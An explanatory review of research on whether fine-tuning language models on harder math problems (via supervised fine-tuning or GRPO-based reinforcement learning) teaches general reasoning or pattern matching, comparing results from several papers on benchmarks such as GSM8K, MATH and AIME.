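# Whether harder training problems teach language models to reason or to match patterns

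## Fine-tuning on problems, and two ways to get them right

Fine-tuning means further training a language model that has already learned from a large body of text. To improve a model's mathematics, developers often fine-tune it on math problems, because a program can check the answers. They have to choose which problems to use, and an obvious way to sort them is by difficulty. Researchers disagree about whether easy and hard problems each teach a model a method that carries over to unfamiliar problems or habits that happen to fit the familiar ones.

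The choice affects results. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Data Difficulty and the Generalization–Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning*, split about 94,000 problems into thirds by the length of the worked solution and trained a separate copy of the same small model on each third. On a standard set of competition problems, the model trained on the middle third scored 68.3%, against 61.1% for the easy third and 61.7% for the hard one. With a second collection of training problems, the easy third scored highest, at 71.7% against 70.1% and 69.0% for the other two. Anyone paying for training data or computing time would like to know in advance which pattern to expect. The scores also don't show what the model learned in each case.

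### Learning from worked solutions

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) needs problems with worked solutions, which people or stronger models write. The base model, meaning the model as it stands before the fine-tuning under study, reads a problem and its solution one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one). At each point it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters so that the token that really comes next gets a higher probability. Formally, it minimises

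$$-\frac{\log p(y_1\mid x)+\log p(y_2\mid x,y_1)+\dots+\log p(y_T\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_{T-1})}{T},$$

where $x$ is the problem and $y_1,\dots,y_T$ are the tokens of the solution. Every token has the same weight in this sum. A stock phrase such as "let us now compute" counts as much, token for token, as the step on which the whole solution turns.

A model's chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps it writes before its answer, and writing these steps can greatly improve accuracy. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju et al., 2021), a model with 6 billion parameters scored 20.6% on a test of school word problems when fine-tuned to write out the steps, and 5.2% when fine-tuned to give the answer directly. But writing out steps doesn't always help. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns et al., 2021) reports that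 models did worse on competition problems when they wrote out steps first than when they answered at once, even though training on worked solutions had helped them.

### Learning from checked answers

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) does not require worked solutions. The model writes its own, a program checks the final answer, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. In *Tulu 3* (2024), which introduced the name, the model receives a fixed reward if its answer is verifiably correct and zero otherwise. Developers often combine the two methods. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) describes SFT on a small set of problems with written reasoning, followed by RLVR on a larger set that needs only questions and answers.

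*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common way to carry out RLVR. For each problem, GRPO works as follows.

1. The model writes a group of attempts. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 per problem; groups of eight are also common.
2. A checker gives each attempt a reward, 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. (*DeepSeekMath* itself used a second, trained model to give the scores.)
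3. The procedure subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the attempt's advantage.
4. Training raises the probability of every token in attempts with a positive advantage and lowers it in attempts with a negative one. A penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from a reference copy of itself.

The arithmetic in step 3 explains much of the later argument about difficulty. If a share $p$ of the attempts is correct, each correct attempt has an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ and each wrong one has an advantage of $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$. With four correct attempts out of eight, the advantages are +1 and −1. With one correct out of eight, the success gets about +2.65 and each failure about −0.38. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that the hardest cases can therefore provide a strong training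 signal when a few attempts succeed. But if all eight attempts fail, or all eight succeed, every advantage is zero, and *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) points out that only the penalty in step 4 then changes the model. The checker looks only at the answer, so a lucky guess and a sound derivation get the same reward, and every token in either of them gets the same advantage.

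The share of a model's sampled attempts at a problem that are correct is the problem's pass rate. Many RLVR studies use it as their measure of difficulty, one of several in circulation, and it is relative to the model: the same problem can have a pass rate of 5% for one model and 90% for another. A related quantity, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. A problem with a pass rate of 10% has a pass@8 of about 57% if the attempts are independent. Estimates from only $k$ attempts are unstable, so *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) recommends drawing a larger number $n$, counting the $c$ correct ones and computing

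$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

*DeepSeekMath* reports that after reinforcement learning, the answer that most of a model's attempts agreed on was correct more often, but pass@k did not improve. The paper interprets this to mean that the model had become more reliable at producing solutions it could already reach, and had not gained new basic abilities.

### The tests that recur

Most studies of training difficulty report scores on the same few tests. The easiest is GSM8K, Cobbe and colleagues' set of about 8,500 grade-school word problems. Each problem takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, and a bright middle-school pupil should be able to solve them all. *SPOT* (2026), a paper on making chains of thought more efficient, gives the exact split as 7,473 problems for training and 1,319 for testing.

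MATH, a dataset from Hendrycks and colleagues, has 12,500 problems from high-school competitions, with 7,500 for training and 5,000 for testing. The problems cover seven subjects and range in difficulty from level 1 to level 5. Hendrycks and colleagues gave 20 of the test problems to university students. One who disliked mathematics solved 8, and a three-time gold medallist of the International Mathematical Olympiad solved 18. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) picked 500 of the test problems at random to form a subset, MATH500, and found it representative of the full test set in level and subject.

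Hendrycks and colleagues class problems from the AIME (American Invitational Mathematics Examination) as level 5, the top of that scale. The MAA (Mathematical Association of America) runs the exam for students who excel in earlier rounds. There are two papers a year, each with 15 questions to answer in three hours, and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Vals AI, a company that evaluates models, puts the median human score at between four and six out of 15. Researchers usually give models both of a year's papers, so each of the 30 questions is worth 3.3 percentage points.

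A test with only thirty questions gives noisy scores. In Inspect Evals' *AIME 2026* (2026), part of a public collection of model evaluations, two small models scored 77% and 40%, with standard errors of about 8 and 9 points, so a lead of three questions is little more than one standard error. Repeated runs average out the randomness in a model's sampling, but they don't remove the error that comes from having so few questions. Skill at easier problems also doesn't guarantee any skill at harder ones. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) compared a range of open models. Several did well on GSM8K, but six of the models, including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, solved none of the AIME problems from 2024 or 2025.

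Competition tests such as AIME have become too easy for the strongest models. Vals AI has archived its AIME test, on which the top models get nearly perfect scores. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) retired the competition tests on their MathArena platform because of saturation and contamination, which means that test questions may have got into the training data. Balunović, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) had already warned in *MathArena* that AIME 2024 is so widely available online that it is hard to tell reasoning from memory. The tests remain useful for the small models used in most difficulty experiments, though contamination can distort their scores too. For example, Yang, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Structured Templates Facilitate LLMs in Tackling Harder Tasks?*, began with a model that scored 28.3% on AIME 2024.

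### What a model might learn about averages

Suppose a developer trains a model on thousands of problems such as "Find the average of 4, 8 and 9." The answer is 7, and the model could learn to solve such problems in two ways. It might learn to add up all the numbers in the question and divide by how many there are. Or it might learn that the average is the value each number would have if the total were shared equally, so total = average × count.

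The first is a solution template, a fixed sequence of steps tied to a recognisable type of problem. Yang and colleagues give nearly this example: sum the numbers, divide by the count, verify the result. The trigger is a surface pattern, a feature of wording, format or familiar shape that predicts the answer without the steps that justify it. Here the pattern is the word "average" next to a list of numbers.

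A model can get a perfect score in training either by reasoning or by matching patterns. In SFT the worked solutions look the same in both cases, and in RLVR the reward is the same. Three altered problems distinguish the two.

| Altered problem | Add every number shown, divide by how many | Use what an average is |
|---|---|---|
| On 12 May, three friends scored 4, 8 and 9 points. What was their average score? | 33 ÷ 4 = 8.25 | 21 ÷ 3 = 7 |
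| Three numbers have an average of 7. Two of them are 4 and 8. What is the third? | 19 ÷ 3 ≈ 6.3 | 21 − 12 = 9 |
| A group of 10 pupils averages 6 points and a group of 30 averages 8. What is the average for all the pupils? | 54 ÷ 4 = 13.5 | 300 ÷ 40 = 7.5 |

A real model may fall between the two. It might have learned to leave out dates, and so get the first problem right, but still answer 7 to the last one by averaging 6 and 8 and ignoring the group sizes. Such a model would have a better template than "add everything", but it wouldn't have learned how average, count and total are related.

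### Four kinds of evidence

The date in the first problem changes the wording but not the required calculation. A perturbation test makes such changes systematically and compares a model's accuracy on the original problems with its accuracy on the altered versions. If accuracy falls when the change should make no difference, the model was relying on something other than the procedure. Song, Han and Goodman (2026), in *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, count good performance that minor variations disrupt as a type of failure, and they list irrelevant information among the things that derail models. An unchanged score is weaker evidence, since the model that has learned to skip dates would also pass. Accuracy can also fall because the altered question is ambiguous or needs more calculation than the original.

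Testing on harder or longer problems is a different kind of check. Liu and colleagues train on generated problems with a set number of arithmetic operations and test on problems with 2 to 20. Success beyond the trained length shows that the model did more than store solutions of a fixed size, but not that it has the concept, because the crude template for averages works on a list of 50 numbers as well as on a list of three. Failure is also hard to interpret, because small errors accumulate. A model that follows the right procedure but has an independent 1% chance of error at each step will complete an 8-step problem without error 92% of the time and a 50-step problem only 61% of the time.

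The missing-value problem and the two groups of pupils require familiar operations in a new arrangement. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, built a test of this sort using an invented procedure resembling differentiation. They trained on some combinations of its rules and held others back. Like tests on longer problems, this is an out-of-distribution test, one whose problems differ in a stated way from those in training. It comes closest to what people usually mean by reasoning, provided the combinations are new to the model. That is hard to establish with ordinary mathematics, because the base model's earlier training may have included them. An invented procedure avoids this problem but is less like the mathematics people want the model to do.

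The remaining approach is to examine how the model got its answer. Reading the written steps catches flawed reasoning that a final-answer score misses. Cobbe and colleagues observed that some solutions reach the correct answer this way, and *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) makes the same objection to tests that check only the answer. But the written steps may not match the computation that produced the answer, so some researchers study the model's internal activity. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks this activity into many features, few of which are active at once. The researchers relate some of these features to basic computation or to multi-step reasoning, and track how often and how strongly they are active during training. Such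 measurements can show that training changed something inside the model, but labelling a feature "multi-step reasoning" is an interpretation that needs support from the model's behaviour.

The evidence still comes mainly from models' behaviour, and Song and colleagues note that it remains controversial whether models follow a human-like reasoning procedure at all. We can avoid settling that question by defining abstract reasoning more narrowly, as using a procedure that still works when the wording, numbers, length or combination of steps changes. Abstraction then comes in degrees, because a skill can survive some of these changes and not others. Lampinen and colleagues found such differences of degree with factual statements. A model fine-tuned on descriptions of fictional celebrities in one direction ("name, then description") had near-zero accuracy in the reverse direction. When the facts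 belonged to a larger connected structure, fine-tuned models did better than chance on reversals. They also did better than chance on simple syllogisms, though even success on these new inferences may come partly from pattern matching, because word associations happen to lead to the right conclusion for some forms of syllogism.

Researchers hold four views on how the difficulty of training problems affects what a model learns. Yang and colleagues hold that carefully chosen hard problems teach a model general procedures, while large numbers of easy ones teach it to imitate patterns. Others hold that easy problems teach as much as hard ones, or that training requires easy problems. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* argues that very hard problems often teach shortcuts, because the rare attempts that earn a reward may have reached the answer by accident.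 Liu and colleagues argue that the best level of difficulty rises with the amount of training data and the strength of the base model, so no single level is best everywhere.

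## The view that harder problems teach general procedures

A model can answer "Find the average of 4, 8 and 9" with a template, so training on such problems may strengthen the template instead of a general procedure. A competition problem that mixes averages with divisibility and counting is less likely to match a remembered solution. If templates fail on hard problems, only attempts that use a general procedure earn the reward, so proponents of this view expect hard problems to teach reasoning.

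Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) suggest in *LIMO* that hard problems might teach general procedures because they call for longer chains of thought, more varied approaches and combinations of distantly related knowledge. They also expect problems unlike those in the model's earlier training to disrupt its fixed patterns of response.

But a problem can be hard without requiring a general procedure. Averaging 60 four-digit numbers gives a model more chances to make a mistake but requires no new rule. A problem might also be hard because it depends on an obscure fact or contains a confusing sentence. The argument also fits RLVR better than SFT, where a model can learn from a hard problem only through the text of the supplied solution. Hard problems tend to have longer solutions, so it is difficult to tell whether a model improved because the problems were hard or because it practiced writing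 long chains of thought.

### Fine-tuning on easy variants

Yang and colleagues came to this view after an experiment failed. They took a complex "parent" problem with a detailed solution, extracted a solution template from it, and had a language model write thousands of variations. They then fine-tuned DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, on this data, hoping it would learn the method behind each type of problem. Instead, its accuracy on AIME 2024 fell steadily as the synthetic data grew from zero to 100,000 problems.

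Yang and colleagues suspected that the generator had copied surface features of the parent problems and left out what made them hard. They generated variants of 1,000 problems from MATH and asked GPT-4 to compare each variant's difficulty with its parent's. GPT-4 judged most of the variants to be much easier. For contrast, they cite a model that scored 30.48% on AIME 2024 after training on about one-fifth as much data from Open-R1, a collection of challenging problems with multi-step solutions. They describe a U-shaped relation between the difficulty of the training data and performance, which they call a "Scaling Law by Difficulty".

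The finding about the generator is useful in itself, since many developers ask language models to write training problems. The evidence for the law is much weaker. The 30.48% in the paper's main results is the score of Yang and colleagues' complete three-stage method. Its final stage starts from the 20,000 or so Open-R1 problems on which the base model did worst, which is one-fifth of 100,000. But DeepSeek-R1, a far stronger model, wrote new solutions that open with an explicit plan. The researchers fine-tuned the small model on 3,843 of these solutions, giving extra weight to the plan's tokens, and then ran GRPO on the whole pool. Any of these steps could have raised the score.

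The stage closest to plain fine-tuning on Open-R1 adds only a short summary of the procedure to each solution and weights that summary more heavily. It scored 27.71 ± 5.98% on AIME 2024, against 28.30 ± 5.88% before training (mean ± standard deviation over eight runs). Training on hard problems with little added to plain fine-tuning therefore left the score roughly unchanged. The full method scored 30.48 ± 2.60%, only 2.2 points above the score before training. That gain is less than one question out of thirty, and about one standard error for a difference between two eight-run averages.

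The highest AIME 2024 score for any of the three stages, 32.67%, came from adding a generated solution template to the prompt, without retraining the model that solved the problems. On GSM8K, the same kind of template shortened the answers by 62% and lowered accuracy from 78.62% to 73.79%. Yang and colleagues think the model follows the template blindly on easy problems and keeps reasoning on hard ones. This fits their general idea, but a model might respond to templates that way whatever problems it had trained on.

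The falling curve doesn't isolate the effect of difficulty either. It tracks the quantity of synthetic data, so it shows only that more of this data made this model worse. The variants also came from a different source than the Open-R1 problems, were less varied because many shared a template, and had solutions in a different style. The model had already learned to reason from 800,000 examples, and training on a lot of repetitive material might have weakened that skill at any level of difficulty. To show a U shape, an experiment would need at least three levels of difficulty with everything else held fixed.

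### Small sets of hard problems

Two projects from early 2025 made hard problems popular as training data by getting large gains from very few of them. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) narrowed 59,029 questions from 16 sources down to 1,000.

1. They removed questions with technical errors or bad formatting, which left 51,581.
2. They removed every question that either of two models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, answered correctly. This left 24,496.
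3. They repeatedly picked a subject area at random and drew a question from it, favouring questions with long solutions, until they had 1,000 questions from 50 areas. (The 1,000 include some from 384 questions that they had accepted earlier because they trusted the source.)

Google's Gemini Flash Thinking generated the solutions. After supervised fine-tuning on this set of problems and solutions, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct's score rose from 26.7% to 50.0% on AIME 2024 and from 84.0% to 92.6% on MATH500. The training took 26 minutes on 16 GPUs.

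Muennighoff and colleagues trained the same model on other selections to find out which part of the recipe mattered. Training on a thousand questions drawn at random gave 36.7% on AIME 2024, and a thousand spread evenly over subject areas gave 26.7%, the same as without the training. A thousand questions with the longest solutions also gave a worse result than the full recipe, with a 95% confidence interval for the difference from −36.7 points to 0. Length is one of the paper's two indicators of difficulty, so choosing by difficulty alone was apparently not enough. Training on all 59,000 questions gave 53.3%, which is statistically indistinguishable from the result with the selected thousand. The choice hardly mattered on MATH500, where every version scored between 90.4% and 93.0%.

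Ye and colleagues selected problems even more strictly. From a pool of tens of millions, they dropped those that a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model solved within a few attempts. They then kept only problems on which much stronger models, including DeepSeek-R1, had low success rates, and balanced the subject areas, which left 817 problems. They also selected the solutions, preferring ones that explained the crucial steps at greater length and included checks of the results. Trained on this data, the same 32-billion-parameter model that Muennighoff and colleagues used reached 57.1% on AIME 2024 and 94.8% on MATH500, up from 16.5% and 79.4% by Ye and colleagues' measurements. The two papers' starting scores on AIME 2024 differ by ten points for the same model, which is a reason not to compare such scores across papers.

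Training on 100,000 problems from NuminaMath, which range from school exercises to olympiads, lowered the model's AIME score to 6.5%. Ye and colleagues themselves attribute this to the uncurated solutions, so the result is weaker support than it appears for using a few hard problems over many mixed ones. Training on OpenThoughts, a set of 114,000 problems with solutions in DeepSeek-R1's long style, gave 50.2%. Most of the gap between the large set and the 817 problems therefore disappears when the large set has good solutions.

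A smaller experiment in the same paper comes closer to isolating difficulty. Ye and colleagues drew 500 problems from levels 1 and 2 of MATH, 500 from levels 3 to 5, and 500 from past AIME exams. DeepSeek-R1 wrote all the solutions. The model trained on AIME problems scored 51.5% on AIME 2024, and the choice of problems made a difference of 16 points. The AIME set has an advantage on that test because past exams are good preparation for it. The other two sets should have had the advantage on MATH500, but the model trained on AIME problems still did best, with 91.2%. This result is better evidence for the view than the AIME score.

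If the 16 points separate the easiest set from the hardest, the model trained on the easiest set scored about 35%, roughly double its score before training. On that reading, somewhat more than half of the improvement came from training on 500 long solutions, regardless of how hard the problems were, and the rest came from using harder problems. Solution quality had an effect of similar size. In another experiment, Ye and colleagues kept a set of 500 problems fixed and varied only how well organised, explained and self-checked the solutions were. Models trained on the best solutions scored about 15 points higher on AIME 2024 and 12 points higher on MATH500 than models trained on the worst.

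Both teams think a model gets its mathematics from earlier training, not from a few hundred fine-tuning problems. Muennighoff and colleagues suppose that the model can already reason and that fine-tuning activates this ability. Their data supports this, since an automatic grader judged only 53.6% of the 1,000 solutions correct. They kept the wrong ones to capture the process of reasoning. A model can learn to work at length and double-check from such solutions, though it can hardly learn correct procedures when nearly half of them are wrong. Ye and colleagues make a similar argument and call the training examples "cognitive templates" that show a model how to use what it knows. When they trained an older model of the same size on the same 817 problems, it reached only 10.0% on AIME 2024. If both teams are right, hard problems in SFT mostly bring out general procedures that the model already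 has.

### Hard against easy at equal numbers

Pei, Pan and colleagues (2025) make the most direct comparison in SFT in *ScaleDiff*. To sort 558,000 problems efficiently, they used AdaptThink, a model trained with reinforcement learning to skip its chain of thought when doing so would not lower accuracy. If AdaptThink's first token showed that it would use a chain of thought, they counted the problem as difficult. This gave 192,000 difficult problems and 366,000 simple ones, all with solutions from one large teacher model. They then trained separate copies of Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct on different subsets. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over ten runs, or three for MATH500. HMMT and BRUMO are two other mathematics competitions.

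| Training problems | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 | BRUMO 2025 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 192,000 simple | 40.7 | 33.7 | 24.0 | 48.3 | 90.4 |
| 366,000 simple | 43.7 | 38.7 | 27.0 | 53.7 | 91.3 |
| 192,000 random | 54.3 | 42.0 | 31.3 | 57.0 | 93.2 |
| 192,000 difficult | 62.3 | 44.3 | 36.0 | 59.0 | 93.9 |
| All 558,000 | 63.0 | 51.7 | 33.3 | 60.7 | 94.6 |

Training on difficult problems produced higher scores on every test than training on the same number of simple ones, and it also outperformed training on nearly twice as many simple ones. The gap on AIME 2024 is 21.6 points, far more than run-to-run variation could explain. This is solid evidence that the difficult set was the better training material for this model.

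The last row is evidence against part of Yang and colleagues' law. The full set adds 366,000 simple problems to the difficult ones, and this addition raised the score on four of the five tests. Easy data may do harm by itself, but it did little harm here when combined with hard data.

Equal numbers of problems also don't mean equal amounts of training. In Pei and colleagues' data, solutions to simple problems are mostly very short, while those to difficult ones are much longer. The base model could handle only 4,096 tokens at a time. The researchers changed a setting to raise this limit to 32,768, but the model still had to learn to use the extra room from long examples, and the simple set had few of them. A model trained on that set might therefore do badly on competition problems, where long chains of thought help most, even if it had learned the right procedures. Comparing difficult and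 simple problems with solutions of matched length would separate the effect of difficulty from the effect of length.

### Writing new hard problems

Human experts write olympiad problems slowly, so several groups have tried to generate them by machine while avoiding the easy variants that Yang and colleagues got. Pei and colleagues trained a generator only on their 192,000 difficult problems, and AdaptThink classed about 88% of its output as difficult. A smaller teacher, Qwen3-8B, wrote the solutions. For comparison, they also trained the generator on all the original problems, keeping everything else the same. With 192,000 generated problems in each case and no further filtering, the model scored 59.0% on AIME 2024 with the difficult-only generator and 47.7% with the general one. The gap was much smaller on AIME 2025, where the scores were 46.7% and 45.0%.

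They also varied the number of generated problems, and scores on AIME 2024 and 2025 kept rising as the number grew to twice the size of the original dataset. Yang and colleagues had seen the opposite with their variants, so generated data isn't harmful in itself. The difficulty of the problems may explain the difference, but so may the long solutions that came with them. The extra problems didn't improve scores on MATH500, an easier test where the model already scored 94.6% and had little room to improve.

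Zhan, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *MathSmith*, create problems without starting from existing ones. They collected about 11,000 concepts with explanations from PlanetMath, an online mathematics encyclopedia. Their generator receives five random concepts and has to combine some of them into a problem, using at least two of nine strategies for making problems hard, such as reversing the logic or adding a distractor. They then improved the generator with GRPO. Besides correct formatting, the reward depended on the length of a teacher model's chain of thought and on whether a majority of the teacher's five answers agreed. Of these two, length had a weight of 0.7 and agreement 0.3, so the reward measured difficulty largely by how much the teacher wrote.

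The researchers took 50,000 problems from their generator and 50,000 from each of several other datasets, and had one teacher model solve them all. Qwen3-8B with extended reasoning averaged 71.8% on three hard tests after training on MathSmith problems, compared with 65.4% before training and 68.2% after training on NuminaMath, the best of the other datasets. The lead over NuminaMath is one question on AIME 2024, two on AIME 2025, and 0.7 percentage points on OlympiadBench, a larger collection of olympiad-level problems.

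The gains didn't extend to easier problems. A 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 89.2% on GSM8K after training on MathSmith problems, almost exactly its score before training. Training on three other datasets raised its score to between 93.3% and 93.9%. Zhan and colleagues suggest that GSM8K's word problems differ too much from competition problems and that excessive reasoning may get in the way. That is plausible, but a general procedure should work on easier problems too. The model that Ye and colleagues trained on 817 hard problems did improve on easier ones. Its score on a new set of elementary problems in Chinese rose from 56.7% to 76.2%, although its training data had no Chinese in it.

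Models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters also did slightly worse when trained on MathSmith's problems than on the rival datasets. Zhan and colleagues attribute this to small models' limited capacity to learn complex problems.

*CogAtom* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2025) builds problems by recombining about 44,000 small reasoning steps extracted from existing solutions. Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 5 of the 30 questions on AIME 2024 after training on 100,000 of these problems, compared with 4 after training on the best rival dataset and only 3 after training on a version of the CogAtom data made for short chains of thought. As with ScaleDiff and MathSmith, it is hard to attribute the improvement to the difficulty of the problems because the length of the reasoning changes too.

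### The hardest tenth in reinforcement learning

RLVR doesn't train on a teacher's text, so the text's length and quality can't confound the comparison. In *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025) asked which tenth of a dataset a developer should use if they have money for only a tenth. They sampled five answers from the base model for each training problem in GSM8K and ranked the problems by pass rate. They then ran GRPO separately on the hardest tenth, the easiest tenth, a tenth from around the median, and a random tenth. Every run had 1,000 steps, each with eight attempts at one problem.

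They also counted the "learnable" steps, those in which the eight attempts didn't all get the same reward. Each cell in the table gives the gain in GSM8K accuracy in percentage points, followed by the share of learnable steps.

| Model | Easiest | Medium | Random | Hardest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 3.5 (3.7%) | 26.7 (24.5%) | 29.5 (19.0%) | 34.2 (34.1%) |
| Qwen3-14B | 8.3 (7.8%) | 24.3 (18.9%) | 34.9 (18.4%) | 39.4 (29.5%) |
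| Phi-4 | 14.9 (6.6%) | 28.5 (23.3%) | 36.2 (21.5%) | 37.3 (40.2%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.5 (20.9%) | 39.4 (42.0%) | 39.4 (39.3%) | 40.3 (55.2%) |

Training on the hardest tenth of the problems produced the largest gain for every model. The same was true on a second task, in which a model has to keep track of seven objects while people swap them. There, training on the hardest tenth raised Qwen3-4B's score by 13.6 points, Qwen3-14B's by 22.4 and Phi-4's by 32.8. That dataset had only 125 training problems, so a tenth of it is 12 problems, and the models must have trained on each one about 80 times. Phi-4 gained at least 28.8 points from every selection of problems.

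Pikus and colleagues explain the results through the arithmetic of GRPO, in which only groups with mixed rewards teach the model how to solve a problem. Suppose a problem has pass rate $p$ and the model makes $G$ independent attempts. The chance that all are correct is $p^G$, and the chance that all are wrong is $(1-p)^G$. The chance of a mixed group is whatever remains:

$$P(\text{mixed}) = 1 - p^G - (1-p)^G.$$

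With groups of eight, this gives the following figures.

| Pass rate | All eight correct | All eight wrong | Mixed group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 66.3% | almost 0% | 33.7% |
| 0.50 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 99.2% |
| 0.05 | almost 0% | 66.3% | 33.7% |
| 0.01 | almost 0% | 92.3% | 7.7% |

The formula is symmetric, so at any moment it favours problems of medium difficulty. A problem that the model solves 5% of the time is as useful as one it solves 95% of the time, and at a 1% pass rate, more than nine steps in ten are wasted. Hard problems have an advantage only because the model improves during training. A problem that starts at 5% then passes through the useful middle range, while one that starts at 95% soon reaches 100% and stops contributing. For Qwen3-4B, the easiest tenth of problems was in that state almost from the start. Only 3.7% of the steps on those problems were learnable, which is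 the share that a constant pass rate of about 99.5% would produce.

Training on the hardest tenth of problems gave Qwen3-4B about 340 learnable steps out of 1,000, while training on the easiest tenth gave it 37. The model trained on the hardest tenth learned more at least partly because it had about nine times as many learnable steps. Across all models and selections, Pikus and colleagues find that the share of learnable steps accounts for about two-thirds of the variation in improvement ($R^2 = 0.66$).

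The share of learnable steps doesn't fully explain the gains. For the two Qwen models and Phi-4, the random tenth had fewer learnable steps than the medium tenth but produced a larger gain. The random tenth's wider spread of difficulty may have helped. For Phi-4, the hardest tenth had nearly twice as many learnable steps as the random tenth, but its gain was only one point larger.

More training signal also needn't mean more abstraction. A mixed group guarantees that the model will change in the direction of its successful attempts, whatever made them successful. Those attempts may have used a better procedure, but they may also have been shorter, put the answer where the checker looks for it, or reached it through flawed reasoning. Pikus and colleagues matched their runs on total training steps, so their comparison partly reflects how often hard problems teach the model anything. Matching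 on useful steps would better isolate what those problems teach.

### Where the gains on GSM8K started

Gains of 34 to 39 points on grade-school problems are surprisingly large for models of this generation. In a second experiment by Pikus and colleagues, Qwen3-4B reached 84% accuracy after training on problems it had solved less than a quarter of the time. If Qwen3-4B ended at about the same level after training on the hardest tenth of problems, it must have started near 50%. The same calculation for Phi-4, which ended at 92%, puts its starting accuracy at about 55%.

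These starting points are implausibly low. Zhan and colleagues report that Qwen3-8B scores 93.4% on GSM8K without extra training or extended thinking. Pikus and colleagues report 86% after their best training. They also found that the model had a pass rate below 25% on 371 of 1,000 GSM8K problems. A model that solves more than nine in ten problems shouldn't fail so consistently on more than a third of them.

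The set-up probably held the scores down. The researchers used compressed 4-bit models, capped answer length, and counted an answer as correct only if the number extracted from it matched exactly. If a model often reached the length limit or gave its answer in the wrong form, the checker would have marked good reasoning as wrong. Some of the improvement would then come from learning to finish in time and present the answer properly. The hardest problems would partly be those with long solutions, so training on them would be an efficient way to teach the model to finish in time. The results for Llama-3.1-8B fit this explanation, because training on the easiest tenth of problems raised the score by 36.5 points, compared with 40.3 for the hardest tenth. Anyone with the saved answers could test the explanation by re-marking them with a more lenient checker and a higher length limit.

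Pikus and colleagues also tested their Qwen3-4B models on the first of the two 2025 AIME exams, to see whether skill on grade-school problems would carry over to much harder ones. With eight attempts per question, the base model solved five of the 15 questions (33.3%), the model trained on hard problems solved six (40.0%), and the model trained on medium problems solved four (26.7%). The model trained on hard problems therefore solved only one more question than the base model, an improvement that Pikus and colleagues call meaningful.

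### What training only on hard problems costs

GSM8K is easy for current models, and even its hardest tenth is grade-school mathematics. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, used the harder MATH dataset and got a much less favourable result. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with GRPO on all the training problems, then measured its accuracy on each one. They discarded the problems it still never solved, sorted the rest by accuracy, and trained a fresh copy of the base model on each level of difficulty. The hard problems in this study are therefore ones the model could solve, but not reliably, even after reinforcement learning.

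The models trained on the hardest problems made little progress on them, even with prolonged training. The researchers found smaller parameter updates on hard problems than on easy ones, which is expected if few groups were mixed. They used 16 attempts per problem. By the formula above, a problem with a 1% pass rate would then produce a mixed group only 15% of the time.

Nevertheless, hard and easy training had different effects on pass@128. The table gives the scores in percent after 512 steps. Minerva is a set of undergraduate-level science and mathematics problems.

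| Training problems | OlympiadBench | Minerva | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 68.8 | 53.9 | 94.3 |
| Easy | 66.4 | 49.2 | 92.5 |
| All | 67.9 | 48.8 | 93.2 |
| Hard | 69.9 | 53.0 | 94.5 |

Training on easy problems narrowed the range of problems the model could solve. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that hard problems widen it, but the model trained on them gained only 1.1 and 0.2 points over the base model on two tests and lost 0.9 on Minerva. They ran each configuration only once, so differences this small may be due to chance. When they repeated the experiment with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, training on hard problems left the model below its starting point on two of the three tests. Its OlympiadBench score fell from 61.0% to 57.8%, while training on all the problems instead lowered it to 50.4%. A safer conclusion is that hard problems preserve a model's range better than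 easy or mixed ones do.

The test problems that the base model never solved give a clearer sign of widening. On these, pass@128 rose steadily as the researchers extended the hard training from 512 to 2,048 steps. Some rise is inevitable, because the base model scores zero on these problems by definition and any lucky success counts as progress. But luck wouldn't produce a steady increase over training, and the model trained on the full dataset didn't match that increase.

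Meanwhile, the same model's average accuracy on MATH500 declined during training. Its overall pass@128 also fell, because losses on problems it used to solve outweighed gains on new ones. Nguyen and colleagues saw the same sequence in a small image-recognition network they trained from scratch on a mix of common and rare image classes. GRPO on the rare classes first raised pass@k, then lowered it as the network forgot the common ones. This forgetting would be surprising if hard problems taught procedures that also cover the easy cases.

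The researchers attribute the slow progress on hard problems to a "primacy bias", meaning that a model leans on what it learned first and changes little afterwards. To measure how little, they replaced the fine-tuned model with a linear approximation around the base model,

$$f_\theta(x) \approx f_{\theta_0}(x) + \nabla_\theta f_{\theta_0}(x)\,(\theta-\theta_0),$$

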